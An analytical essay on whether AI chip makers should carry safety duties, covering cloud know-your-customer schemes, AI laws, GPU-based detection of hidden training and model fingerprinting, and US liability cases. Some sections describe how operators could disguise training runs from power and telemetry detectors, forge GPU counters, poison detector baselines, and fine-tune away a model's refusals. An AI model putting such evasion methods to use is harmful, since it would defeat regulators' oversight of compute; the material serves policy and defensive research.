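Egan and Heim prefer this scheme to controls on chip sales because it is reversible. A government can't take back an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, but a cloud provider can end a rental when new information arrives. The scheme would probably also cost little, because only a few companies train the largest models. By comparison, financial institutions in the United States, which have to check vast numbers of customers, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022.

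Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts until Congress made that a crime. A developer could likewise divide a project among several cloud providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, though competition law may restrict such sharing. Splitting a training run is inefficient, because the chips need fast connections to one another. Weak enforcement may be a greater danger. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duty, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

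The scheme also leaves out smaller models that are dangerous, including some that could help with biological or chemical weapons. Egan and Heim accept this gap because checking everyone who rents a few chips would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

They leave open whether companies that sell hardware should eventually carry out the same checks, but think the president would probably have to grant new legal authority for that. Nvidia could be covered even without that authority, since they list the company among the providers of advanced computing power.

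### What became of the American rule

On 29 January 2024 the US government proposed a version of these checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal drew on Executive Order 14110 and on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to combat hacking from abroad. American cloud providers would have had to collect every foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and keep these records for two years after the account closed, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

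The proposal exempted an account once the provider had established that the customer and all its owners were American. It would therefore not have covered a dangerous model that an American company trained in an American data centre. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to such cases.

The rule apparently never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked one of the two orders it was based on. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) also leaves it out of a list of rules that BIS was working on, though the list includes a separate plan to make companies report on advanced models and large computing clusters.

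By then Washington was also dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden-era export rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that without it, no American export control would restrict renting out cloud computing. BIS has since restricted data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, but that rule concerns who gets computing power, not whether their models are safe.

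### Where AI safety laws put the duty

The main AI safety laws place their duties on developers. None of them makes a chip maker responsible for the models that run on its chips.

The EU's AI Act applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market. A provider must document how it trained the model and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act deals with hardware mainly in its documentation rules, which require a provider to state how much compute it used for training.

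One article of the Act does deal with suppliers. A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. A lawyer could argue that a GPU is such a component. Even then, Nvidia would only have to help its customer meet the customer's own obligations, probably by supplying technical documents, and wouldn't have to inspect the system.

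California's frontier-model law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for a report. Neither law gives safety duties to chip makers or cloud providers as such.

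An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, keep records on them and be able to shut down their computing promptly. These requirements were close to what Egan and Heim had proposed. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 left them out. Lawmakers have thus been much more willing to put duties on developers than on cloud providers.

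Nvidia may still have duties under these laws, because it also trains AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Nvidia among twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that new legislation increasingly builds these policies into its reporting requirements. If Nvidia trained a large enough model, it would have the same obligations as any other developer, whoever had made the chips.

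The latest major proposal also places all its duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, government agencies or licensed organisations would test these models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei mentions chips only when he calls for strict export controls and for blocks on China's remote access to data centres.

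Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to obey these rules, which makes the proposal more credible than a chip maker's suggestion that developers should do the work. But large developers can afford compliance more easily than small competitors can, so the rules could also benefit Anthropic.

### An altered model on private servers

The hardest case for this view is an open-weight model that nobody runs in the cloud. Suppose a developer publishes a model with a trillion weights that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer has trained it to refuse to help with attacks. Somebody using a pseudonym fine-tunes the model until it no longer refuses, and posts the altered version online. A criminal group downloads this version and uses it to break into hospital networks, running it on 16 H100s in two second-hand servers of its own. At $25,000 each, the chips would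 have cost about $400,000 new.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | What the model could do in tests, and that others could undo its safety training | The release of the weights, but nothing afterwards |
| Modifier | Which safeguards the fine-tuning removed | The altered version |
| Cloud provider | Nothing, unless the modifier rented chips for the fine-tuning | At most that one short job |
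| Server owner (the criminal group) | Everything | The attack |
| Chip maker | Who first bought the chips, often a server maker | Nothing, unless it had built in a control before the sale or by an update the owner installed |

The person who modifies the model is clearly to blame but would probably escape the AI safety laws. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25, far more than it takes to remove a refusal. California's law covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations on a model. Ordinary criminal law may apply to the modifier, but the police would first have to identify them.

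The know-your-customer scheme would not have covered the group if it had rented the chips, either. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, sixteen H100s running for 30 days perform at most about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 1/6,000 of 10^26. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for model development and left large-scale inference for later work. A cloud provider might still have noticed the attacks on other networks, or received complaints about them, and closed the account.

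Supporters of chip-level controls therefore have a serious objection, since neither the developer nor a cloud provider can stop the attack once it begins.

Defenders of developer duties answer that the developer controlled the model's release. It knew that somebody would remove the safety training, so it could have tested the model without it. Its staff can fine-tune a copy to be as dangerous as possible and measure how much that copy would help an attacker. If it would help a lot, the developer can keep the weights private and serve the model from machines it controls. A law could require this test and let the government block the release, as Amodei's outline would. Developers could still release most open-weight models. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, opposes a ban on them and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", although Anthropic sells access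 to private models that compete with them.

This answer works only for developers that obey such a law. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, and an American requirement to test models before release would not have bound it. The EU's AI Act does cover foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but a fine doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Amodei says of safety rules in general that one company not following them is enough to put the public at risk.

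The chip maker has much the same problem, because it sold the group's H100s to someone else years ago with no built-in check. A duty that began in 2027 would affect only new chips, and it would help only if those chips could detect an altered model. The objection shows that developers and cloud providers can't prevent every attack, but not that the chip maker could prevent this one more cheaply.

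Cloud providers are more useful against attackers who want to run the model on many chips. A group that wanted to use 10,000 H100s would have to either rent them or spend about $250 million to buy them and find up to 14 megawatts of power. To catch a group that rents, cloud providers' know-your-customer checks would have to cover inference as well as training.

In the case of the small group with two servers, the least-cost avoider may be outside the AI industry. Software companies can use the same model to find the flaws first, and hospitals can install the fixes. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. These defenses would be like the household in Calabresi's example moving away from the factory. A hospital with old equipment and a small budget could fairly ask why it should pay for them.

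## Can a chip tell what model it is running, and whether it is safe?

A check in the chip would have stopped the criminal group only if the chip could have recognised the altered model and there had been grounds to block it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably tell training, inference and other work apart. Researchers can now do this fairly well. Recognising one particular model is much harder, and nobody can yet certify that a model is safe.

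### What a chip can observe

To run a model, a GPU needs unencrypted access to its weights, inputs and outputs, because computing on encrypted data is still far too slow, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. But the GPU's circuits receive only tables of numbers and instructions to multiply them. The driver also handles the size and sequence of those instructions, the memory a program reserves and the traffic to other chips, but none of this shows what the numbers represent.

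Most experiments therefore measure the physical effects of the calculation rather than the numbers. In inference, data passes forward through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, and its power draw briefly dips.

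*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that separates training from other workloads, including cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. It uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. The detector has to look at patterns over time because a simple threshold on the ratio of calculation to memory traffic fails. In 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training, that ratio was in the range typical of training.

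In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current with a probe clamped around the power cable of an H200, the H100's successor, instead of relying on the GPU's own readings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe but gave the detector no examples of training workloads. The detector learned only what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged anything else.

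| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine of the GPU's own readings, once a second | Current in the power cable, 10 million times a second | Current in the power cable, 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, at most eight GPUs together | One H200 | One H200 |
| Material | 1,404 runs | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 23.4 hours of recordings with one small model |
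| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on models new to the detector | All 188 hidden training episodes found, typically within three seconds |
| Disguises new to the detector | 92.2% caught on average, 43% for the hardest | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth | At least 99.9% of five-second windows caught |

The last row matters most for enforcement, because someone who wants to hide a training run will try a new disguise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the detector to catch them. At first, the detector caught only 6% of training when they varied how busy the GPU was. After they retrained it on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

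The disguise that was hardest to detect in both studies mixes a lot of inference with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that stores its changes in a small extra file. The LoRA updates are so brief that most of a recording shows only inference. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate for this disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the dip in power.

Disguises also slow training, by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. A 100-day training run would then take between 139 and 326 days, which would seriously deter a company racing its competitors. But the delay wouldn't deter somebody who only wants to undo a model's safety training. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that this can take a few dozen examples and a few minutes. Even at the slowest rate, a ten-minute job would take only 33 minutes.

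False alarms would be a problem in a large data centre. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single GPU. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. The model in the experiment also had only 168 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples. Heim and colleagues had warned in 2024 that laboratory results might not carry over to working data centres.

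An operator could also sabotage Kimpson's method while the inspectors are first recording normal work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely, and the inspectors had no sign that anything was wrong.

A few checks estimate the size of the model as well as identifying the kind of work. *Wave* (2026) uses detailed counters inside the GPU to test whether a model is larger or smaller than its operator claims. Rahman and Tajdari put its accuracy at distinguishing types of inference at 87 to 93%. However, collecting the counter data makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, which might be acceptable for an occasional spot check but not for continuous monitoring.

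All these methods depend on training and inference staying different, and Ansari expects the difference to shrink. Even if it doesn't, a rule that treats inference as harmless would miss an attack carried out with a finished model.

### Encryption and forged readings

Cloud customers can increasingly hide their work from the company that owns the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes Nvidia's version, called confidential computing. Data travels to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it only inside protected memory that the machine's owner can't read. In tests on its newer chips, Nvidia found that this barely slowed an open model with 397 billion weights, so speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid it.

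The protection also turns off detailed measurement, since counters could leak a customer's secrets. Nvidia offers a developer mode with the counters on, but that mode disables the security protections. A hospital therefore can't use confidential computing for patient records and be subject to a check like *Wave* at the same time. A probe on the power cable should still work, because the chip draws current even when its data is encrypted.

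Even without encryption, the readings may be false. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. They suggest sending the GPU puzzles and timing its answers, since a GPU that is secretly doing other work will answer late. This roughly measures how busy the chip is, but doesn't show what it is doing.

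Forgery is less of a concern in the cloud, where the provider, not the customer, controls the host. Rahman and Tajdari think a regulator monitoring companies that run their own chips would need readings that the owner can't alter, a signature on each reading and protection for the monitoring software. Chip makers are well placed to supply the first two.

### Recognising a particular model

Power readings are of little use for telling models apart. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that a detector fitted only to the training of Meta's Llama models also recognised the training of Alibaba's Qwen models. This helps anyone looking for hidden training, but it also means that the two families look much alike in power readings.

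If the driver can read the file, a hash identifies it exactly. For a toy model with a single weight, stored as the digit 1, the standard method SHA-256 produces a 64-character string that begins 6b86b273. Changing the weight to 2 produces a string that begins d4735e3a, and you can't tell from the two strings that the files were almost the same. Similarly, slightly changing one weight in a model with a trillion would make no noticeable difference to its answers, but it would produce an unrelated hash.

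This is why altered copies get past a list of forbidden models, and why a list of approved models blocks even harmless changes. Many users, for example, quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. The answers stay nearly the same, but almost every number in the file changes. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and users increasingly post their own adaptations. The certificate proposal exempts weak models to keep the list short, but a hash can't show which models are weak.

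Some researchers look for traits that survive such changes. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern that makes it refuse harmful requests. The method recognised the origin of 76 adapted models with high accuracy, and it still worked after a model had been quantised, fine-tuned or merged with another. It was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, so it is least reliable on copies altered in this way, which are the most important ones for a safety check to find.

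Other fingerprints are secret responses that a developer trains into the model. *EverTracer* (2025) found that further fine-tuning reduced recognition of one such fingerprint to nearly 0%. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, lists pruning, which removes some of the model's weights, as another change a fingerprint has to survive. Developers want fingerprints mainly to prove that somebody copied their model, and a fingerprint that works fairly often may be enough for that. A chip that refuses to run a model would need a much lower error rate.

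Even a paying customer has trouble finding out which model a cloud service is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could advertise a model with 405 billion weights but serve one with 70 billion to save money.

Recognizing a model is much easier when the machine's owner wants to prove what it is running. With confidential computing, the hardware can attest to the program and model it has loaded. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates this as near-term, because the technology exists but the large AI services don't yet offer it to customers. A company could use it to show a regulator that it runs an approved model, but a criminal group with its own servers would leave it off. It also isn't completely secure, since Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke Nvidia's protection at low cost.

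Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a method for treaties that avoids trusting the AI chips at all:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record hashes of everything that goes in and out of the servers.
2. Inspectors later pick some of these hashes at random and ask the operator for the data behind them.
3. The operator enters that data into an isolated computer system, so that its secrets don't leak.
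4. This system runs the declared model again and checks whether the outputs match.

If the operator had used a different model, the outputs would normally differ. The design is still a draft. It needs guards and regular inspections, and a hardware error that flips one bit could make an honest operator's hash fail to match. But it can work with existing hardware and without Nvidia's help.

### Certifying a model as safe

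Even if every chip could recognise every model, somebody would still have to decide which models are safe enough to run. The certificate proposal acknowledges that nobody has a dependable test for this. Cankaya mentions that a treaty could approve only AI systems that pass a standard set of tests, updated as testing improves.

Passing the tests would be evidence only about the dangers they covered and the version tested. If a model passed because it wasn't capable enough to do serious harm, the result wouldn't show whether its more capable successor was safe. An altered copy from an anonymous user would need new tests, and the authority couldn't ask the user how they had changed it.

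The test results that companies report today are a weak basis for a certificate. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and finds commercial technology behind 15 of them. Reports on capability tests are among the 15, but Ansari describes them as "descriptive, not independent". A regulator can learn from them that a company ran a test and what the result was. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules.

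The 15 also include account checks, limits on the number of requests, output filters and restrictions on the tools a model may use. The company that serves the model operates nearly all of these, and none needs a special chip. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, but Ansari notes that controls on the platform around it can remain.

Those outside controls matter because a model's weights don't determine how dangerous it is. A model that can only write text might describe how to break into a network. If someone connects the same model to the internet and lets it run programs, it may be able to carry out the attack. The danger also depends on whether someone instructs the model to help a security team or to search for targets.

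The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in a piece of software in 1% of its attempts, and the user can easily check whether a flaw is real. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. An evaluator who made only ten attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

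Cankaya considers the use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect, even with access to the inputs and outputs. A hospital's security staff and a criminal group might both ask a model to find the flaws in the hospital's software. The GPU would do the same multiplications for both, and the model might give both the same correct answer.

### How far any check could reach

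Even a perfect check in AI chips would miss models that can run without those chips. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 10 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Gomes cites the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, as a sign that developers now routinely publish small versions for local use. Small models are weaker than the best ones in data centres, but they keep improving.

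A given level of ability also requires less hardware over time. Gomes cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Gomes cautions that training has not become cheaper at nearly this rate.

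But extra work at inference can replace some of the training. Ansari gives the example of a capability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training but might need only 10^24 if the finished model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. By the earlier arithmetic, 290 H100s instead of 29,000 could then do the training in 100 days. They would cost about $7 million and draw about 0.2 megawatts, which is easy to hide in an ordinary building. Nobody has measured this trade-off precisely, and it probably varies greatly from task to task.

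A developer could also split a training run among many sites, though this makes the run less efficient. If it divided 29,000 chips equally among 100 sites, each would have only 290. Detectors on single chips might still recognise the training, but not that all the sites were working on the same model. Cloud providers could combine their records, if each could reliably recognise training by its own customers. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on set-ups with several GPUs, but all the GPUs were in one machine.

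No maker has announced a function that would let AI chips already in use check a model. By Voronoi's figures, the chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone equalled about 4.5 million H100s, roughly enough for 150 training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. Some monitoring of existing chips is still possible without the chip maker doing anything new. Nvidia GPUs have provided the nine basic readings since the Pascal generation of 2016, so a cloud provider can use these readings now, and inspectors with access to a building could attach probes to the power cables.

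### Which of the five duties survive

Chip makers can still be required to know their customers, because this depends on sales records and not on anything the chip can detect. They can also be required to know where their chips are, for new chips and for older ones whose owners install the software, because location verification measures a distance and needs no information about the model.

A chip maker could be given only a crude duty to limit what customers do. It could build in a cap on the connections between chips, or supply signed readings that help a regulator find large, undeclared training runs, but it could not block bad uses while allowing good ones. Since the readings are most useful to whoever monitors the data centre, the chip maker would have to make them trustworthy, and the cloud provider or an inspector would have to act on them.

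Requiring chip makers to check models before they run would not ensure that the models are safe. A chip could confirm that a file is identical to one on a list, and a willing owner could prove this to others. But a list of forbidden models would miss altered copies, and a list of approved models could at best contain those that somebody had tested and not yet found to be dangerous. Chip makers could not meet a requirement to guarantee more than that, because nobody can yet do so.

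The duty to pay for harm doesn't require a chip to detect anything, so these limits don't rule it out. But they make it hard to argue that a chip maker should have recognised a particular dangerous model and stopped it.

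## Would a court hold a chip maker liable for what others build?

A court could order a chip maker to pay for an attack even though its chips could not detect one. American law gives a victim three main ways to sue a supplier. To win a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the supplier owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Product liability applies to defective goods. A supplier can also be liable for aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to somebody else's wrongdoing. State judges have developed much of this law case by case, so the outcome can depend on where the victim sues.

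Suppose the criminal group with two second-hand servers launches an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, a patient's operation goes wrong as a result, and the patient sues Nvidia, which made the servers' 16 H100s. Under current law, the patient would probably lose on all three claims.

### The component-parts rule

Courts have long had to decide when the maker of a part answers for the finished product. Many follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. If the part itself is defective and the defect causes harm, its maker is liable. If the part is sound, the victim has to prove all of the following:

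1. The maker took a substantial part in integrating the component into the design of the finished product.
2. The integration made the finished product defective.
3. That defect caused the harm.

The institute's reasoning is close to the least-cost-avoider argument. Without this limit, a company that sold sound parts would have to learn enough about each customer's business to check designs it did not help develop.

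Federal appeals courts applied the same reasoning to DuPont in the 1990s. DuPont had sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that used it in jaw implants. The implants broke up inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont had known what Vitek was making, but the courts rejected the claims because Teflon had many safe uses and DuPont had not designed the implants.

Nvidia would be in an even better position after an ordinary chip sale, because it never sees the model. It also isn't clear that the chip is a component of the model. A GPU running the model is at least part of the system that produces the harmful answer. But a GPU used for training is more like a tool for making the model than a component of it, because the trained model is a file of numbers.

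The patient's best reply would be that the H100 was defective because it had no safety check. In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Nobody has yet designed a chip that can recognise an altered dangerous model, so the patient would have no alternative to point to. The chip maker's defence will weaken if somebody builds one. Location checks already exist, which makes it easier to argue that a chip should have reported where it was, but that wouldn't help a patient whose attackers bought their chips legally in their own country.

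Chip makers sometimes do more than sell chips. Suppose Nvidia's engineers help the developer train its model on 29,000 H100s by improving how the chips exchange data. This raises the chips from 40% to 50% of their top speed and cuts the training from 100 days to 80. Under the institute's commentary, technical advice about a component isn't substantial participation by itself. The patient would also have to prove that the engineers' work made the model defective, but it only made the training faster. The developer chose the data, tested the model and decided to release the weights.

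The answer could be different if the engineers' work affected safety. They might compress the weights to speed up the model and inadvertently weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Or they might help redesign a chatbot service in a way that lets some requests skip the output filter. In both cases, they would have helped design the part that failed.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim of this kind go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. She also sued Google as the maker of a component, alleging that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its language models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true. The claim also concerned language models, which shape what a chatbot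 tells a teenager much more directly than a chip does.

The EU's new product liability directive similarly lets a component maker escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product.

### Three Supreme Court cases on helping wrongdoers

A victim who can't show a defect could still argue that Nvidia aided and abetted the attackers. The Supreme Court has recently rejected three attempts to hold companies liable for what other people did with their products or services, and the justices agreed on the result each time.

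*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017, in which a gunman killed 39 people on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS). One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that allows American victims of terrorism to sue anyone who aids and abets it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, had recommended its content through their algorithms, and had done too little to remove it.

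The Court held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had given ISIS the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched content to users regardless of what the content was. The family mainly objected that the companies had failed to stop ISIS, but the Court found no general duty for communications companies to cut off customers who use their services for crime. The family also had not shown that the platforms played any particular part in the nightclub attack.

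The Court contrasted this with *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman had lived with a burglar for five years and kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. When he killed a man during a burglary, a court held her liable too, although she hadn't been there, because she had knowingly helped run the criminal business.

*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is closer to the chip trade, since guns also pass through several sellers. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over guns that reached its drug cartels. Its basic theory was that the companies had failed to take reasonable care to prevent trafficking (Celis, 2025). But a federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits. The statute has an exception for companies that knowingly broke a law on selling guns (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados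 Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025), so Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who made illegal sales.

The Court found that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that a manufacturer had helped with. Most of the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who sold to the dealers. Mexico also argued that the manufacturers could have imposed stricter rules on dealers, but the Court held that a company isn't an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to police. An ordinary merchant doesn't become responsible for buyers' crimes just by knowing that some of them will misuse the goods.

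No similar statute protects chip makers. Mexico needed to prove aiding and abetting only because the gun statute blocked its negligence claims, so the Court did not have to decide how much care a manufacturer owes to strangers. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises that the ruling did not give even gun makers blanket immunity.

In *Cox v. Sony*, which the Court decided on 25 March 2026, the internet provider Cox had much more specific information. Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices of illegal music sharing by Cox's customers. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), they argued that Cox had kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while it cut off people who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded the music companies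 $1 billion.

The Supreme Court rejected the theory behind that award. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and internet access has many lawful uses. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep broader grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

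Nvidia surely knows that some criminals use its GPUs, but after these rulings that general knowledge would do little to help a victim's case. If courts extended *Cox* beyond copyright, even a warning about a particular customer might not make Nvidia liable, as long as it only kept publishing the same drivers for everyone.

The Court left more room for claims against people who sell dangerous goods in suspicious ways. In *Taamneh* it discussed *Direct Sales v. United States*, a 1943 case in which it had upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiracy. The company sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed, and the authorities had already warned it that criminal doctors were among its customers. A chip maker might be in similar trouble if it knew that a customer was attacking hospitals and kept sending that customer more GPUs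 and engineers to set them up.

| What the chip maker did | Closest rule or case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sold standard GPUs to a server maker | Component-parts rule; *Smith & Wesson* | Not liable |
| Made a developer's training faster | Component-parts rule | Probably not liable |
| Kept publishing its usual drivers after complaints about a customer | *Cox* | Probably not liable |
| Helped to design a chatbot service whose filter then failed | Component-parts rule; *Garcia* | Possibly liable |
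| Kept supplying chips and engineers to a customer it knew to be attacking hospitals | *Direct Sales* | Probably liable |

These are only predictions, since no American court appears to have ruled on a chip maker's liability for an AI model. The three Supreme Court cases concerned terrorism, guns and copyright. A state court hearing an ordinary negligence claim could draw on their reasoning but would not have to follow it.

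### Negligence and the Ukrainian lawsuits

In a negligence case, the patient wouldn't have to prove that Nvidia meant to help anyone, so negligence is the most promising claim in principle. But courts are reluctant to hold companies responsible for crimes by strangers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), decided before the federal statute protected gun makers, New York's highest court held that they owed no duty to people whom criminals had shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court reasoned that the chain of sales from the factory to the gunman was too long and that the manufacturers had too little control over it.

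One exception, negligent entrustment, applies to someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, such as a car owner who gives the keys to a drunk friend. A cloud provider that ignored obvious signs of an attack might fit this description, but Nvidia rarely deals with the person who ends up using the GPU.

The closest test for chip companies so far is a group of Texas lawsuits over Russian weapons. Lawyers sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics on behalf of five Ukrainians whom Russian missiles and drones had injured or killed. The suits concern export controls and diversion, not AI models, but they raise the question of whether a chip company must pay when strangers use its products to kill. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas Instruments accused of enabling Ukrainian bombing deaths* (2025) reported that the claims included negligence and negligence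 per se. Under negligence per se, a company that breaks a safety law can be found negligent without a separate debate about what a reasonable company would have done.

According to The Texas Lawbook, the plaintiffs alleged that the companies had "extensive notice" from government agencies, forensic investigations and the press that their products were reaching Russian and Iranian weapons makers. They said the companies still failed to screen their distributors properly. After a federal court took over the five suits and combined them, the plaintiffs dropped their request to return to state court. The Texas Lawbook also reported that their lawyer, Mikal Watts, said the plaintiffs had learned that the US government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that the companies' practices broke export law.

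*Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) describes the arguments Judge Sidney Fitzwater heard on 19 May 2026. The lawyer for Texas Instruments said that finding a company's chips in missiles was not enough, and that the plaintiffs had to show that the particular weapons that hit them contained these companies' chips and that the chips got there through misconduct. The plaintiffs' own complaint mentioned chips from many manufacturers. Intel's lawyer added that export control is a federal matter, so a Texas court could not impose its own duties.

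Robert Julian, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, replied that federal export law already requires companies to know their customers and look for red flags. When the judge asked how anyone could know what ordinary care was in this business, Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." That question would be even harder in a case about AI safety. Export rules at least set out what a company should check, while a court would find almost no established practice for how a chip maker should guard against dangerous models.

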